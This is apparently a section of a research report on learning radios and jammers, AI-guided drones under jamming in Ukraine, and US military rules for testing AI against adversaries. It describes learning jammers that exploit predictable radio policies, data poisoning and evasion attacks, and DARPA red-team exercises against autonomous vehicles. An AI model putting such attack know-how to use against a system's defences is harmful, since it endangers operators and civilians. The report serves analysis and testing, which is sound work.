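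Some anti-jamming research involves no contest between the two sides. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose sites for radars. Its layouts covered about as much of the area as those found by evolutionary search, and it ran about 7,000 times faster, but the jammers did not move after the radars were placed.

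### When the jammer learns too

Zhang and colleagues then added a jammer with its own deep Q-network. It blocks three neighbouring channels at a time, while a conventional jammer sweeps the whole band. The learning jammer receives the same spectrum data as the radio, and it intercepts the receiver's acknowledgements to determine whether each attack worked.

In the main comparison, the jammer updated its policy a tenth as often as the radio did. The radio's throughput was about 10% higher than with an approximate equilibrium policy. By definition, no radio can beat the equilibrium value against a jammer that plays its own equilibrium policy, so a real gain of this kind means that the jammer was predictable. (The equilibrium policy came from a trained network and may also have fallen short of the true equilibrium.)

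The radio's throughput depended on how fast the jammer learned. It reached about 95% when the jammer stopped learning and 70% when the jammer updated as often as the radio. The radio, its learning method and the channels were the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues describe no jammer that learned faster than the radio, which is the case a military user would most want to see.

A jammer can also attack the learning itself. In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) set up sixteen channels, two of which were usable at any moment. The usable pair moved in a regular pattern. Without jamming, the trained radio chose a usable channel about 95% of the time. The jammer could block only one channel per step and started with no knowledge of the radio's network. Under attack, the radio's accuracy was 20% or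 less about 80% of the time.

The drop is larger than blocking one channel would cause. A radio that still followed the pattern and picked at random between the two usable channels would get through nearly half the time. This radio usually did about as well as one choosing at random among all sixteen, probably because it can't tell a jammed channel from a bad one and so learned a false pattern from the attack. When the radio began to find a new policy, the jammer went silent so that the radio would return to its old one. The jammer then retrained for 200 steps and attacked again. Even when limited to jamming 30% of the time, it held the radio's accuracy to 34.6%.

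Wang, Zhong and colleagues propose defences that make the radio less predictable. In one, the radio ranks the channels and picks among them with set probabilities instead of always taking the best. In another, it trains two policies whose channel sequences have as little in common as possible and switches between them under attack. They report significant improvements against the same retraining jammer.

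What the jammer can observe matters as much as how it learns. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025), the learning jammer observes the state of the whole network, which few real jammers could do. If an operator hid the acknowledgements, a jammer like that of Zhang and colleagues would lose its reward signal and have to guess whether its attacks worked.

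### Training both sides together

Engineers can also train a jammer and a receiver against each other from the start, a method known as self-play. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies self-play to drones that chase other drones, describes a well-known problem in which each side adapts to its current opponent and loses the ability to beat earlier ones.

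In the five-channel game, the radio learns to go where the sweeping jammer has just been, so the jammer learns to stay put. The radio then learns to avoid the jammer's last channel, and the jammer starts moving again. Each new policy beats the one before it, and the radio may never learn to choose channels at random. Fictitious self-play trains each side against a mixture of all the opponent's past policies. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture tends towards the equilibrium. A later version draws opponents from a pool and favours those that are hardest to beat.

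Radar games quickly become too large to solve exactly. In the small example in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024), a radar picks one of three frequencies for each of three parts of a pulse, and the jammer picks one frequency. That makes 27 × 3 = 81 combinations per pulse. The study's adaptive jammer looks back ten pulses, which gives about 10¹⁹ possible histories. Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, therefore use a method from computer poker. The program plays the game many times, calculates how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts probability towards those that would have done better.

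A receiver can also learn during the contest by keeping its regret low. Regret is the difference between what the receiver scored and what the best single fixed choice would have scored against the same jamming. In the five-channel game, the jammer must spend a fifth of its time or less on at least one channel, so a radio that had stayed there would have got at least 80% of its messages through. A receiver with little regret comes close to that figure against any jammer, and it can do better against a predictable one. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, prove a regret bound for a frequency-hopping radar facing an intelligent repeater jammer. In their simulations, their method learned faster and resisted jamming better than reinforcement learning did. However, a regret bound describes average performance over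 a long contest, and a missile engagement may last only seconds.

### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

The largest public contest of learning radios was DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ended in 2019. Teams wrote software for radio networks that had to share a band without a central controller. They competed on the Colosseum, a test bed in which 256 real software-defined radios communicate through a computer that imitates the paths between them. The Colosseum hosted thousands of matches and scrimmages, according to DARPA (2019). GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize. RCR Wireless reported that the team won the final by one point.

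The contest did include jammers. *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed* (Yim, McKeever and Barcklow, 2019) describes them as transmitters that sent tones, noise or modulated signals, either on fixed frequencies or sweeping across the band. The radios got no warning of the settings. In one test, the jamming grew over eight stages from a single stationary band of noise to several sweeping at once, with pauses in between. The paper shows results for three teams. Two stayed on their channels and lost their links, while the third team's radios detected the jamming and fitted their transmissions into the gaps. Hill (2018), in *Jammers, wildfires and malls*, reported that the jamming scenario surprised the teams, who had submitted their code weeks earlier.

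This was a fair test of how radios cope with unfamiliar interference, but the jammers followed preset schedules and did not respond to the radios, so the test measured little about jammers that adapt.

The rival teams adapted, although the scoring discouraged them from doing serious harm. Shea and Wong explain in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment* that if any team fell below its threshold, every team's score was capped at that of the lowest. A team that could have earned 80 points would get 30 if it drove a weak rival down to 30. Some hostility was still worthwhile. Shea and Wong's system, which grew out of their contest entry, can take over channels from higher-scoring teams partly to interfere with them. But unlike an enemy, no team in this contest gained by driving another's score to zero.

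The winners' account provides the most useful evidence for electronic warfare. Shea (2020), in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, reports that rivals changed their strategies, and probably their radios, rapidly in the last few weeks. The team's trained channel-selection program "couldn't catch up", and the team switched to an expert system, meaning rules written by people. The contest was meant to advance learning radios, but the winning entry apparently chose its channels by these rules. Shea also says that the team never had enough training data, even with the Colosseum. The learned program lost mostly to engineers who rewrote code between matches, much as armed forces reprogram jammers between missions.

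Shea and Wong later trained a deep Q-network to choose how many channels a team should use, and it did better than an equal split of the band. All five teams used identical radios, so the experiment did not test how the network would perform among different systems.

### A score belongs to a pairing

| Study | Opponent in training | Opponent in testing | Could the opponent learn? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
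| Sagduyu and colleagues | Jammer with a listening threshold | The same jammer, at two positions | No, it only reacted | 1.8 bits/s/Hz, against 0.02 at full power |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sweeping jammer and learning jammer | The same, at several learning speeds | Yes | 95% throughput if the jammer stops learning, 70% if it keeps pace |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | None before the attack | Jammer that retrains | Yes, and so could the radio | 95% accuracy falls to 20% or less most of the time |
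| Spectrum Collaboration Challenge | Rival teams and earlier scenarios | Rival teams and scheduled jammers | Rivals yes, jammers no | Winning team replaced its learned program |

These results depend on the jammer as well as the radio. A test of Zhang and colleagues' radio would give 95% against a frozen jammer and 70% against one that keeps adapting, and both figures would be correct. Performance in the field also depends on the jammer, but there the enemy chooses it. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, note that jamming and the techniques against it have long developed together, so a pairing measured this year may not exist next year.

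Testers can still evaluate the radio without relying on one opponent by freezing its policy, training new jammers against it for as long as the budget allows, and reporting its worst score alongside the score that random hopping would guarantee. In the five-channel game, the policy that scores 100% against a sweeping jammer would score 0% on this test, compared with the 80% guaranteed by random hopping. A second test would let the radio keep learning while the jammers learn at several speeds, some faster than the radio, because a radio that adapts can lose by adapting too slowly. As with attacks on classifiers, neither test proves that no stronger jammer exists.

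## Reports from war and from fielded systems

The jammers in those simulations followed rules that the experimenters had written. In Ukraine, neither side knows the other's rules, and each changes its signals when the old ones stop working. Public accounts of this contest come from soldiers, officials, manufacturers and journalists. Most of the equipment they describe doesn't use machine learning, so a failure under jamming is weak evidence about machine learning until it is clear which part failed.

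### Satellite-guided weapons over Kyiv

Weapons that navigate by satellite are a useful comparison because jamming can make them miss even though they have no learned components. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A jammer can drown out those signals or send imitations with false timing (spoofing). A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to an error of 300 metres in the measured distance to a satellite.

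Ukraine defends Kyiv partly with a jamming system called Lima. During air-raid alerts, residents' phones often place them in Lima, Peru, according to *Así es la guerra radioeléctrica que Ucrania está usando contra Rusia*, a report from the Spanish news agency EFE in El Imparcial, dated 5 December 2026. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst, said that Russia can no longer use its Kinzhal missiles effectively because Lima neutralises them. According to the same article, electronic warfare can't stop ballistic missiles, and analysts usually count the Kinzhal as one. Both claims can be true if the jamming makes the missile miss without bringing it down.

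Russia and Ukraine countered each other's drone and jamming tactics several times in about three months. In early autumn, Ukrainian jamming diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv, according to unnamed military experts cited by El Imparcial. Russia then began steering its Shaheds, long-range attack drones, by radio in real time, and in October it hit bridges and warehouses more successfully. Ukraine soon fielded a system to jam the radio links as well. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jammed Shaheds fly around the city searching for a signal instead of falling, which gives the air defences more time to shoot them down.

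By early December, Russia had switched to what Beskrestnov calls autonomous guidance. The drone takes its last satellite position and uses its own sensors to steer towards a target, such as a point in the city centre. Kovalenko said Russia programs the drones to strike several kilometres from where they lose their connection.

This needn't involve machine learning. Navigators have long used dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, a heading and the distance travelled. Its errors grow with distance, so a one-degree error in heading moves the point of impact by about 175 metres after 10 kilometres. Beskrestnov's remark in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that Russia now attacks Kyiv practically "at random" fits dead reckoning. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv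 chaotically* (2026) reports that the drones select targets with on-board systems, which could mean a network that recognises buildings or merely a preset distance. All three outlets rely on Beskrestnov for this point, so they count as one source, and he works for one of the two governments.

Success is also hard to define. El Imparcial reports that jamming and air defences together stop about 87% of Russian drones, yet attacks on the capital killed at least 32 people that week. A jamming crew counts a drone it has pushed off course as a success, but the drone may still fall on a market or a housing block.

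### Jamming by hand

*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how a unit in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade interferes with drones' control signals. Its officer, call sign Secret, compares a control signal to a song. His soldiers can play something louder, which in radio terms is noise. They can also play another rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can't tell the two voices apart, which corresponds to sending a signal that resembles the operator's own.

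Some drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit switches its jammer on until the drone turns round, then off until the drone comes forward again. Repeating this can keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. Learning jammers exploited predictable radios in much the same way in simulated contests, but here people worked out the drone's behaviour. For a time, the unit also sent a false command that made drones disconnect from their operators and fall. This stopped working, presumably because Russian engineers changed the software.

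Secret showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit deployed its system, and the later maps showed drones avoiding the position. The maps are better evidence than his word alone, but he chose them, and there is no similar area without a jammer for comparison. Russian planners may have had other reasons to change their routes.

Outside analysts assess the effectiveness of Russia's jamming differently. Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI* reports that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found Russian forces to have the most formidable counter-drone capabilities in the world. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, argues that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's fleet of small drones, although video links remain very vulnerable. Both can be true, since a force can lose many cheap drones and still have enough left to fight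 with.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Jamming is a strong reason to put a neural network on a drone. Valle (2026) explains in the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still fly the drones by hand, while networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. The control link tends to be weakest on that stretch, close to the enemy and often low to the ground.

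The networks on these drones work on camera images, not radio signals. They resist jamming because they do without the radio link for a while, so even a perfect record would not be evidence that a modulation classifier or a jamming recogniser can classify signals correctly under attack.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means one or two. CSIS counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, rather than requiring one on a specific point of the target. The comparison is also uncontrolled, so the newer drones may differ from the older ones in more than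 their guidance.

The HX-2, a strike drone made by the German company Helsing, has the fullest public record. Helsing told the defence publisher Janes that onboard AI makes the drone "immune to electronic warfare". Janes took this to mean that the HX-2 could still find and attack targets after losing contact with its operator.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders of Helsing's HX-2 drones after problems in front-line tests. According to the summary in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026), three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators. Bloomberg's sources also said that some of the AI components meant to provide autonomous control were missing. *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (BB.lv, 2026)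 reports, citing an internal German presentation, that only 25% of the drones took off in tests with one Ukrainian brigade, partly because of catapult faults.

Helsing (2026) rejected the report the same day. It said that the front-line tests had succeeded, that the unit involved had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that hit rates were at or near 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It also denied to Bloomberg that the HX-2 often failed at take-off.

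If Bloomberg's sources are right, the links failed under ordinary jamming, and the component meant to keep working without them was missing. The tests would then be poor evidence of whether the network itself is reliable.

*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a later visit by a reporter for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle to a crew near Pokrovsk. The crew's commander said that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself and flies on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed one. He also said that, like most drones, it is vulnerable to electronic warfare. This may be because the pilot has to confirm the target, so a jammer that cuts the link before then stops the attack, however well the drone recognizes targets. Removing the confirmation step would eliminate this weakness but would let the drone choose whom to attack.

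The HX-2's reputation has improved since January. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reports rising interest among Ukrainian units. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that two German one-way attack drones passed live-fire trials in November. Neither development shows how often the HX-2's autonomous guidance succeeds under enemy jamming.

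The American company Anduril has a similar dispute over two drones. About 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones went to Ukraine in 2022, and DroneXL (2025), retelling a Reuters investigation, quotes a complaint that "everyone was having problems" with Russian jamming. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius attack drone in 2024 because it lost communication and missed its targets. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two Altius crashes in tests in November 2025, one after a dive of 8,000 feet. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets and, as the Ukrainian site dev.ua reports, that such problems are typical of weapons development.

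The OECD incident database entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classes these failures as an AI hazard because the drones are AI systems. But jamming can cut the radio link of any remotely piloted aircraft, and the accounts of Ghost and Altius don't trace the losses to a learned component.

| System | Who reports it | Learned component | Strength of the evidence |
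|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided weapons over Kyiv | Ukrainian adviser and analysts, through El Imparcial | None described | Good that jamming diverts them, weak on how many |
| Drones held in place by a jammer | The officer in charge, through Laichter and Moroziuk | None described | Good on the method, with no measured rate |
| Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation | CSIS | Takes over part of the flight | Large reported gain, with no controlled comparison |
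| HX-2 | German officials, a Ukrainian crew and Helsing | Recognises targets | Good that jamming affects it, conflicting on hit rates |
| Ghost and Altius | Operators and former staff, through Reuters; Anduril disagrees | Present, but no evidence that it failed | Good that links failed, weak on AI |

### Detectors and learning jammers

Radio-frequency drone detectors are closer to the classifiers in the laboratory studies, because many of them identify a drone from its transmissions. *This anti-drone tech is used in Ukraine, NATO airspace after flyovers* (Brooks, 2025) reports that two Danish makers of anti-drone equipment saw a surge of new clients after drones flew over sensitive sites. Such demand reflects fear of drones at least as much as the detectors' accuracy.

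Learned drone detectors lose accuracy on signals unlike their training data, so their makers must update them when drones begin to use new radio links. Published figures on how often they do this, or on how many drones a detector misses before an update, are hard to find, so operators can't tell from open sources whether a detector still works.

Updating a detector cannot compensate for some changes in drones. PubAffairs Bruxelles, in a summary of lessons from the war, notes that both sides evade electronic warfare by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and others that steer by computer vision. A drone controlled through a cable sends no radio signal to its operator, so a detector that relies on that signal has nothing to classify, whether or not its rules were learned. Radar, microphones or cameras may still detect the drone.

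There is even less evidence of jammers that learn in combat. PubAffairs Bruxelles describes a shift to "intelligent" methods after Russia modernised its satellite-navigation receivers, but its examples are false coordinates and corrupted data packets that overload the receiver's logic, both of which engineers can design by studying the receiver. The summary also concludes that armies have used AI in Ukraine mainly as an enabler, not as an independent decision-maker. In the jamming crews that Laichter and Moroziuk describe, soldiers likewise identify unfamiliar signals and try out countermeasures themselves.

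### How fast units reprogram

"Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. Over Kyiv, Russia changed its method of guidance twice in roughly three months. Smaller changes probably come much faster. According to a commentary in Defense Daily, the standard for equipment in Ukraine is updates "within days", though the commentary includes no measurements.

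A recogniser may work well until the enemy changes signals, then work badly until its update arrives.

| Enemy changes signals every | Update takes 5 days | Update takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Out of date 11% of the time | Out of date 44% of the time |
| 7 days | Out of date 71% of the time | Always out of date |

The calculation assumes that each update fixes the problem completely and that the crew notices the change at once. The second assumption is optimistic, because a classifier that cannot output "unknown" gives the crew no warning, so the delay may include days before anyone knows something is wrong.

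Updating a learned system also takes several steps. Someone has to record and identify the new signal, retrain the model, check that it still recognises the old signals, and deliver the software to the units. Retraining may take hours, and identifying the signal can take longer. A unit that writes a rule by hand can skip most of these steps, as Secret's soldiers do when they find a command that works and pass it on. The rule may be cruder, but the unit can use it the same day.

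Manufacturers can join this cycle too. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, did poorly at first and that the company improved it in response to feedback. The HF-1 has since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. The HX-2 crew has a support chat with the company, which says it is adapting the drone to the enemy's constantly changing electronic warfare. But if testing a new version takes longer than the enemy needs to change signals, a commander must choose between a tested version that is out of date and a current one that nobody has tested properly.

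El Imparcial reports that Russia has about 46 working satellites in its Rassvet constellation and needs 220 to 250 for full coverage. The constellation could let operators steer drones over Ukraine through an internet link, and Ukraine has a few months to prepare. Russia is also using an optical navigation system called Susanin, which relies on photographs its drones took during earlier attacks. Beskrestnov considers it very imprecise so far, but satellite jamming won't affect it.

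### Why field reports can't give a failure rate

Militaries keep much of the evidence secret. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the performance of Anduril's equipment, citing laws on state secrets, according to a copy of the Reuters article held by LexisNexis. The HX-2 crew told DW that they had found several shortcomings but would not make them public. Both decisions make military sense, because the enemy could exploit a published weakness. Outsiders therefore learn of failures mostly through leaks, which include only what the leakers choose to disclose.

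Successes are easier to film than failures. The DW reporter watched one HX-2 mission. The motor at first failed to start, and the crew later abandoned the flight because of cloud. On the next mission, with no reporter present, the drone hit a truck, and the soldiers showed the video afterwards. Nothing suggests that the video is misleading, but missions that never take off leave no such footage. The crew had also chosen the day for its weather, so a hit rate from such flights applies only to days that look good enough to fly.

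Drone makers have money at stake, and their trials differ from war. Helsing's near-perfect hit rates come from trials in countries where no Russian unit was trying to stop the drones. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms can't get access to ranges where they could refine their products under realistic conditions. Even an honest company may therefore not know how its product will perform at the front. Buyers, rival companies and soldiers who prefer another drone also have interests, so leaked complaints deserve as much caution as press releases.

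Studies by outsiders help, but they have limits. Ifri (2026), a study by the French Institute of International Relations, drew on interviews with soldiers, companies and officials in Ukraine and NATO countries. Its researchers have no stake in any one drone, but they depend on the people who agreed to talk, and they thank a Ukrainian colonel for comments on the draft.

The main problem is the missing denominator, the number of attempts against which to count the hits. Suppose a unit receives 100 drones, 25 take off and 15 hit their targets. The maker can accurately report a hit rate of 60% per flight, while a critic can accurately report that 85% of the drones hit nothing. The same problem affects the HX-2 dispute, in which Helsing called the hit rate of the "first flights" encouraging while the leaked figure concerned drones that never flew. In January, Helsing also reported delivering several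 hundred drones a month, yet in July it told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. It is not public how many of the delivered drones crews had tried to launch.

Even a complete count would not show why each drone missed. A drone can miss because of jamming, cloud, a flat battery, a bad launch or a network that misclassified a shed as a truck. Separating these causes requires flights with and without jamming, and with and without the network, while everything else stays the same, and nobody at the front can run that experiment. Vincent (2026) reports in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* that officials in the United States now evaluate counter-drone products against common test standards so that they can compare them.

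### Computed perturbations in combat

The interference described in these reports is conventional: noise, imitated signals, false commands, false satellite timing and corrupted packets. None of the reports describes an opponent using a computed adversarial perturbation in combat.

The simplest explanation is that Russian and Ukrainian units rarely need anything more elaborate. Schwennesen observes that frequency hopping on cheap drones follows a predictable design, which an opponent could in theory imitate, yet Russian forces have done far better with broadband noise than with systematic deception. A computed perturbation takes far more preparation and needs a worthwhile target, and the best-known learned systems at the front process images, not radio signals. Such targets will appear if armies come to depend on learned signal classifiers, as the laboratory attacks on drone detectors suggest.

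The lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried an adversarial attack. A drone detector under such an attack would miss a drone, and its crew would have no reason to suspect more than a weak signal or an unfamiliar drone model. To find the cause, the crew would need a recording of the I/Q samples from the moment of the error. Engineers could then run the recording through the same network and repeat the test with random noise of equal power in place of the interference. If only the original interference caused the error, they could look for the same pattern in other recordings. These tests are impossible if the detector discards its samples after each decision.

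## Military test standards and what trials can show

Test ranges allow controlled comparisons that aren't possible at the front line. Armed forces also have written rules about how much of this testing a system needs before it enters service, and the most detailed public rules are American.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* stated that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 revision requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will do so against adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described the revision to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

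The directive's newer wording, which calls for sufficient confidence, is easier to defend than the old wording because no finite trial can ensure anything about an opponent's next move. But the directive specifies no failure rate or confidence level, so someone now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. It gives the under secretary for research and engineering oversight of setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The section on testing still gives the purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and it doesn't limit which countermeasures count.

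That section and the ones around it make several demands that bear on learned systems:

- Designers must make AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".
- Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that crews or engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data.
- After the first operational test, any change to the system needs further testing, to check that critical safety features still work.

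The last two conflict when an enemy changes signals every few weeks, as Russia did over Kyiv, and the directive lets the people who run the programme decide how to balance them.

Most weapons that choose their own targets also need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those the officials approved. Each approval is therefore based on expectations about what the enemy will do, which can become outdated even if the weapon stays the same. In that case the directive relies on monitoring, which the service that owns the weapon must arrange. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements.

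Outsiders can't see how the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons work in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears in news coverage up to early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

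The update's changes are hard to predict. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change and that the Pentagon had already announced an update.

The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to keep up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not meant to work in. The second definition suits electronic warfare better, because an opponent often does best by creating conditions the designers did not intend. By contrast, the department's own ethical principles, which the directive repeats, commit the department to testing only within a system's "defined uses". But the definition of robustness sets no minimum level of performance, so the vehicle recogniser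 whose accuracy fell from 97% to 23% on new ground would still meet it.

The memorandum should lead to standard test methods. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit methods for testing and verifying AI. The White House would review these before any publication. The memorandum also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress funds one.

A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In a letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". This goal differs from hiding a launcher because the attacker needs one particular wrong label at one place, which usually takes more power than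 causing any error. In the LoRa experiments, perturbations that ruined a network's accuracy passed as a chosen device only a fifth of the time. However, a single success would be enough for the attacker. A trial that counts only missed targets would not measure this risk.

### How American testers are supposed to test AI

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing comes later, with the finished equipment and realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage. The office behind it acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components".

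The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for the later stage, starting with the data. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on another and share a third set with the testers. The testers keep a separate set to themselves, which must have no items in common with the others and must include examples unlike the training data.

The rule is good, but it treats segments cut from one recording as different items, so they could still end up on both sides of the split, as they do in public drone benchmarks. The manual requires test plans to describe how the data sets differ in origin, which gives a careful tester a way to catch this overlap, but someone in a hurry could follow the letter of the rule and miss it.

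The manual is more specific than most of the academic literature about which attacks to include, but much less specific about how strong they must be. Live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives and how lethal it is, must include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or make it produce inaccurate results. The manual does not specify the attacker's power, knowledge or number of attempts, or require an attack designed around the system's defences. One quick gradient attack, added in software, might be enough to meet the requirement.

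Test teams can have an advantage over most academic attackers, because the manual tells them to seek contracts that give them the training data, architecture and trained parameters. With these, they could attack the system as an enemy with a captured receiver would.

Under the manual, testing also continues after fielding. Testers must support monitoring of the system in use, timely detection of drift in its input data, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Because training twice on the same data can produce different models, as the manual warns, trial results apply only to the version that was flown.

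The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", though there are plans to add these when test procedures mature. It therefore leaves out programs that learn which waveform or channel to use against a jammer. Yet it lists "cognitive electronic attack", a term for jamming that adapts to its target, among the threats live-fire testing should cover. Under the manual, testers should expose a radar to a jammer that adapts, but they have no agreed procedure for testing a radar that learned its own responses to jamming.

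### Systems outside the weapons rules

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, so the same network can fall under strict rules or none of them, depending on what it connects to.

| System | Directive's testing rules | Senior review | Operational-test manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that picks its own targets with a learned recogniser | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Missile that recognises a target an operator has chosen | Yes | No | Yes |
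| Jammer that attacks enemy radars without an operator | Probably | Probably not | Yes, unless it uses reinforcement learning |
| Software that proposes targets to a commander | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Modulation classifier that only informs analysts | No | No | Yes |

The two entries marked "probably" depend on a clause that exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Jamming a radar seems to qualify for this exemption, but the clause refers to a separate policy on non-lethal weapons that may define such force more narrowly.

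The bottom rows matter most for signal classification. For example, a listening post identifies an emitter as an air-defence radar, an analyst marks it on a map, and an aircraft later fires a missile at the mark. Even if the missile went through every test in the directive, the classifier that supplied the target went through none of them unless someone applied the manual, which covers AI-enabled systems in general. The analyst saw the classifier's label but not the I/Q samples.

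CSIS argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes a narrower remedy, updating the existing definitions. Either change would help only if it covered the classifier at the start of the chain, but it is hard to see where to stop, since weather forecasts also affect whom a missile hits. A workable test might be whether a wrong output could put a person or object on a target list without a further check against an independent sensor.

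The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence and not only to weapons, so it covers signal classifiers. NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, include reliability in terms very close to the American ones, with testing and assurance inside well-defined uses throughout a system's life. They bind governments only as far as each one writes them into its own procedures. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist adversarial examples, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

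### What official programmes have found

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) is one of two programmes on deceiving AI run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It began in 2019 and funded theory, defences and shared tools for testing them, including a software test bed called Armory and more than a thousand photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. Most of its test problems used images, video or speech. GARD made it easier to check a proposed defence against strong attacks, but its public products don't assess any fielded system.

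DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to address that gap, acknowledging that attacks on military AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It plans to build a model AI red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in repeated exercises. The team can combine physical objects, computed perturbations, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. This is a better design than most published experiments because the attackers can use whichever method works, so the exercises could also show that an ordinary jammer is enough without a computed perturbation. Detailed results would show an enemy which weaknesses to exploit, so much of what the program finds will probably stay secret.

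The lack of a demonstration in DARPA's account is weak evidence of how hard such attacks are, because hardly anyone had tried them in the open under operational conditions. But it also means that nobody could cite a field trial showing that the laboratory results carry over.

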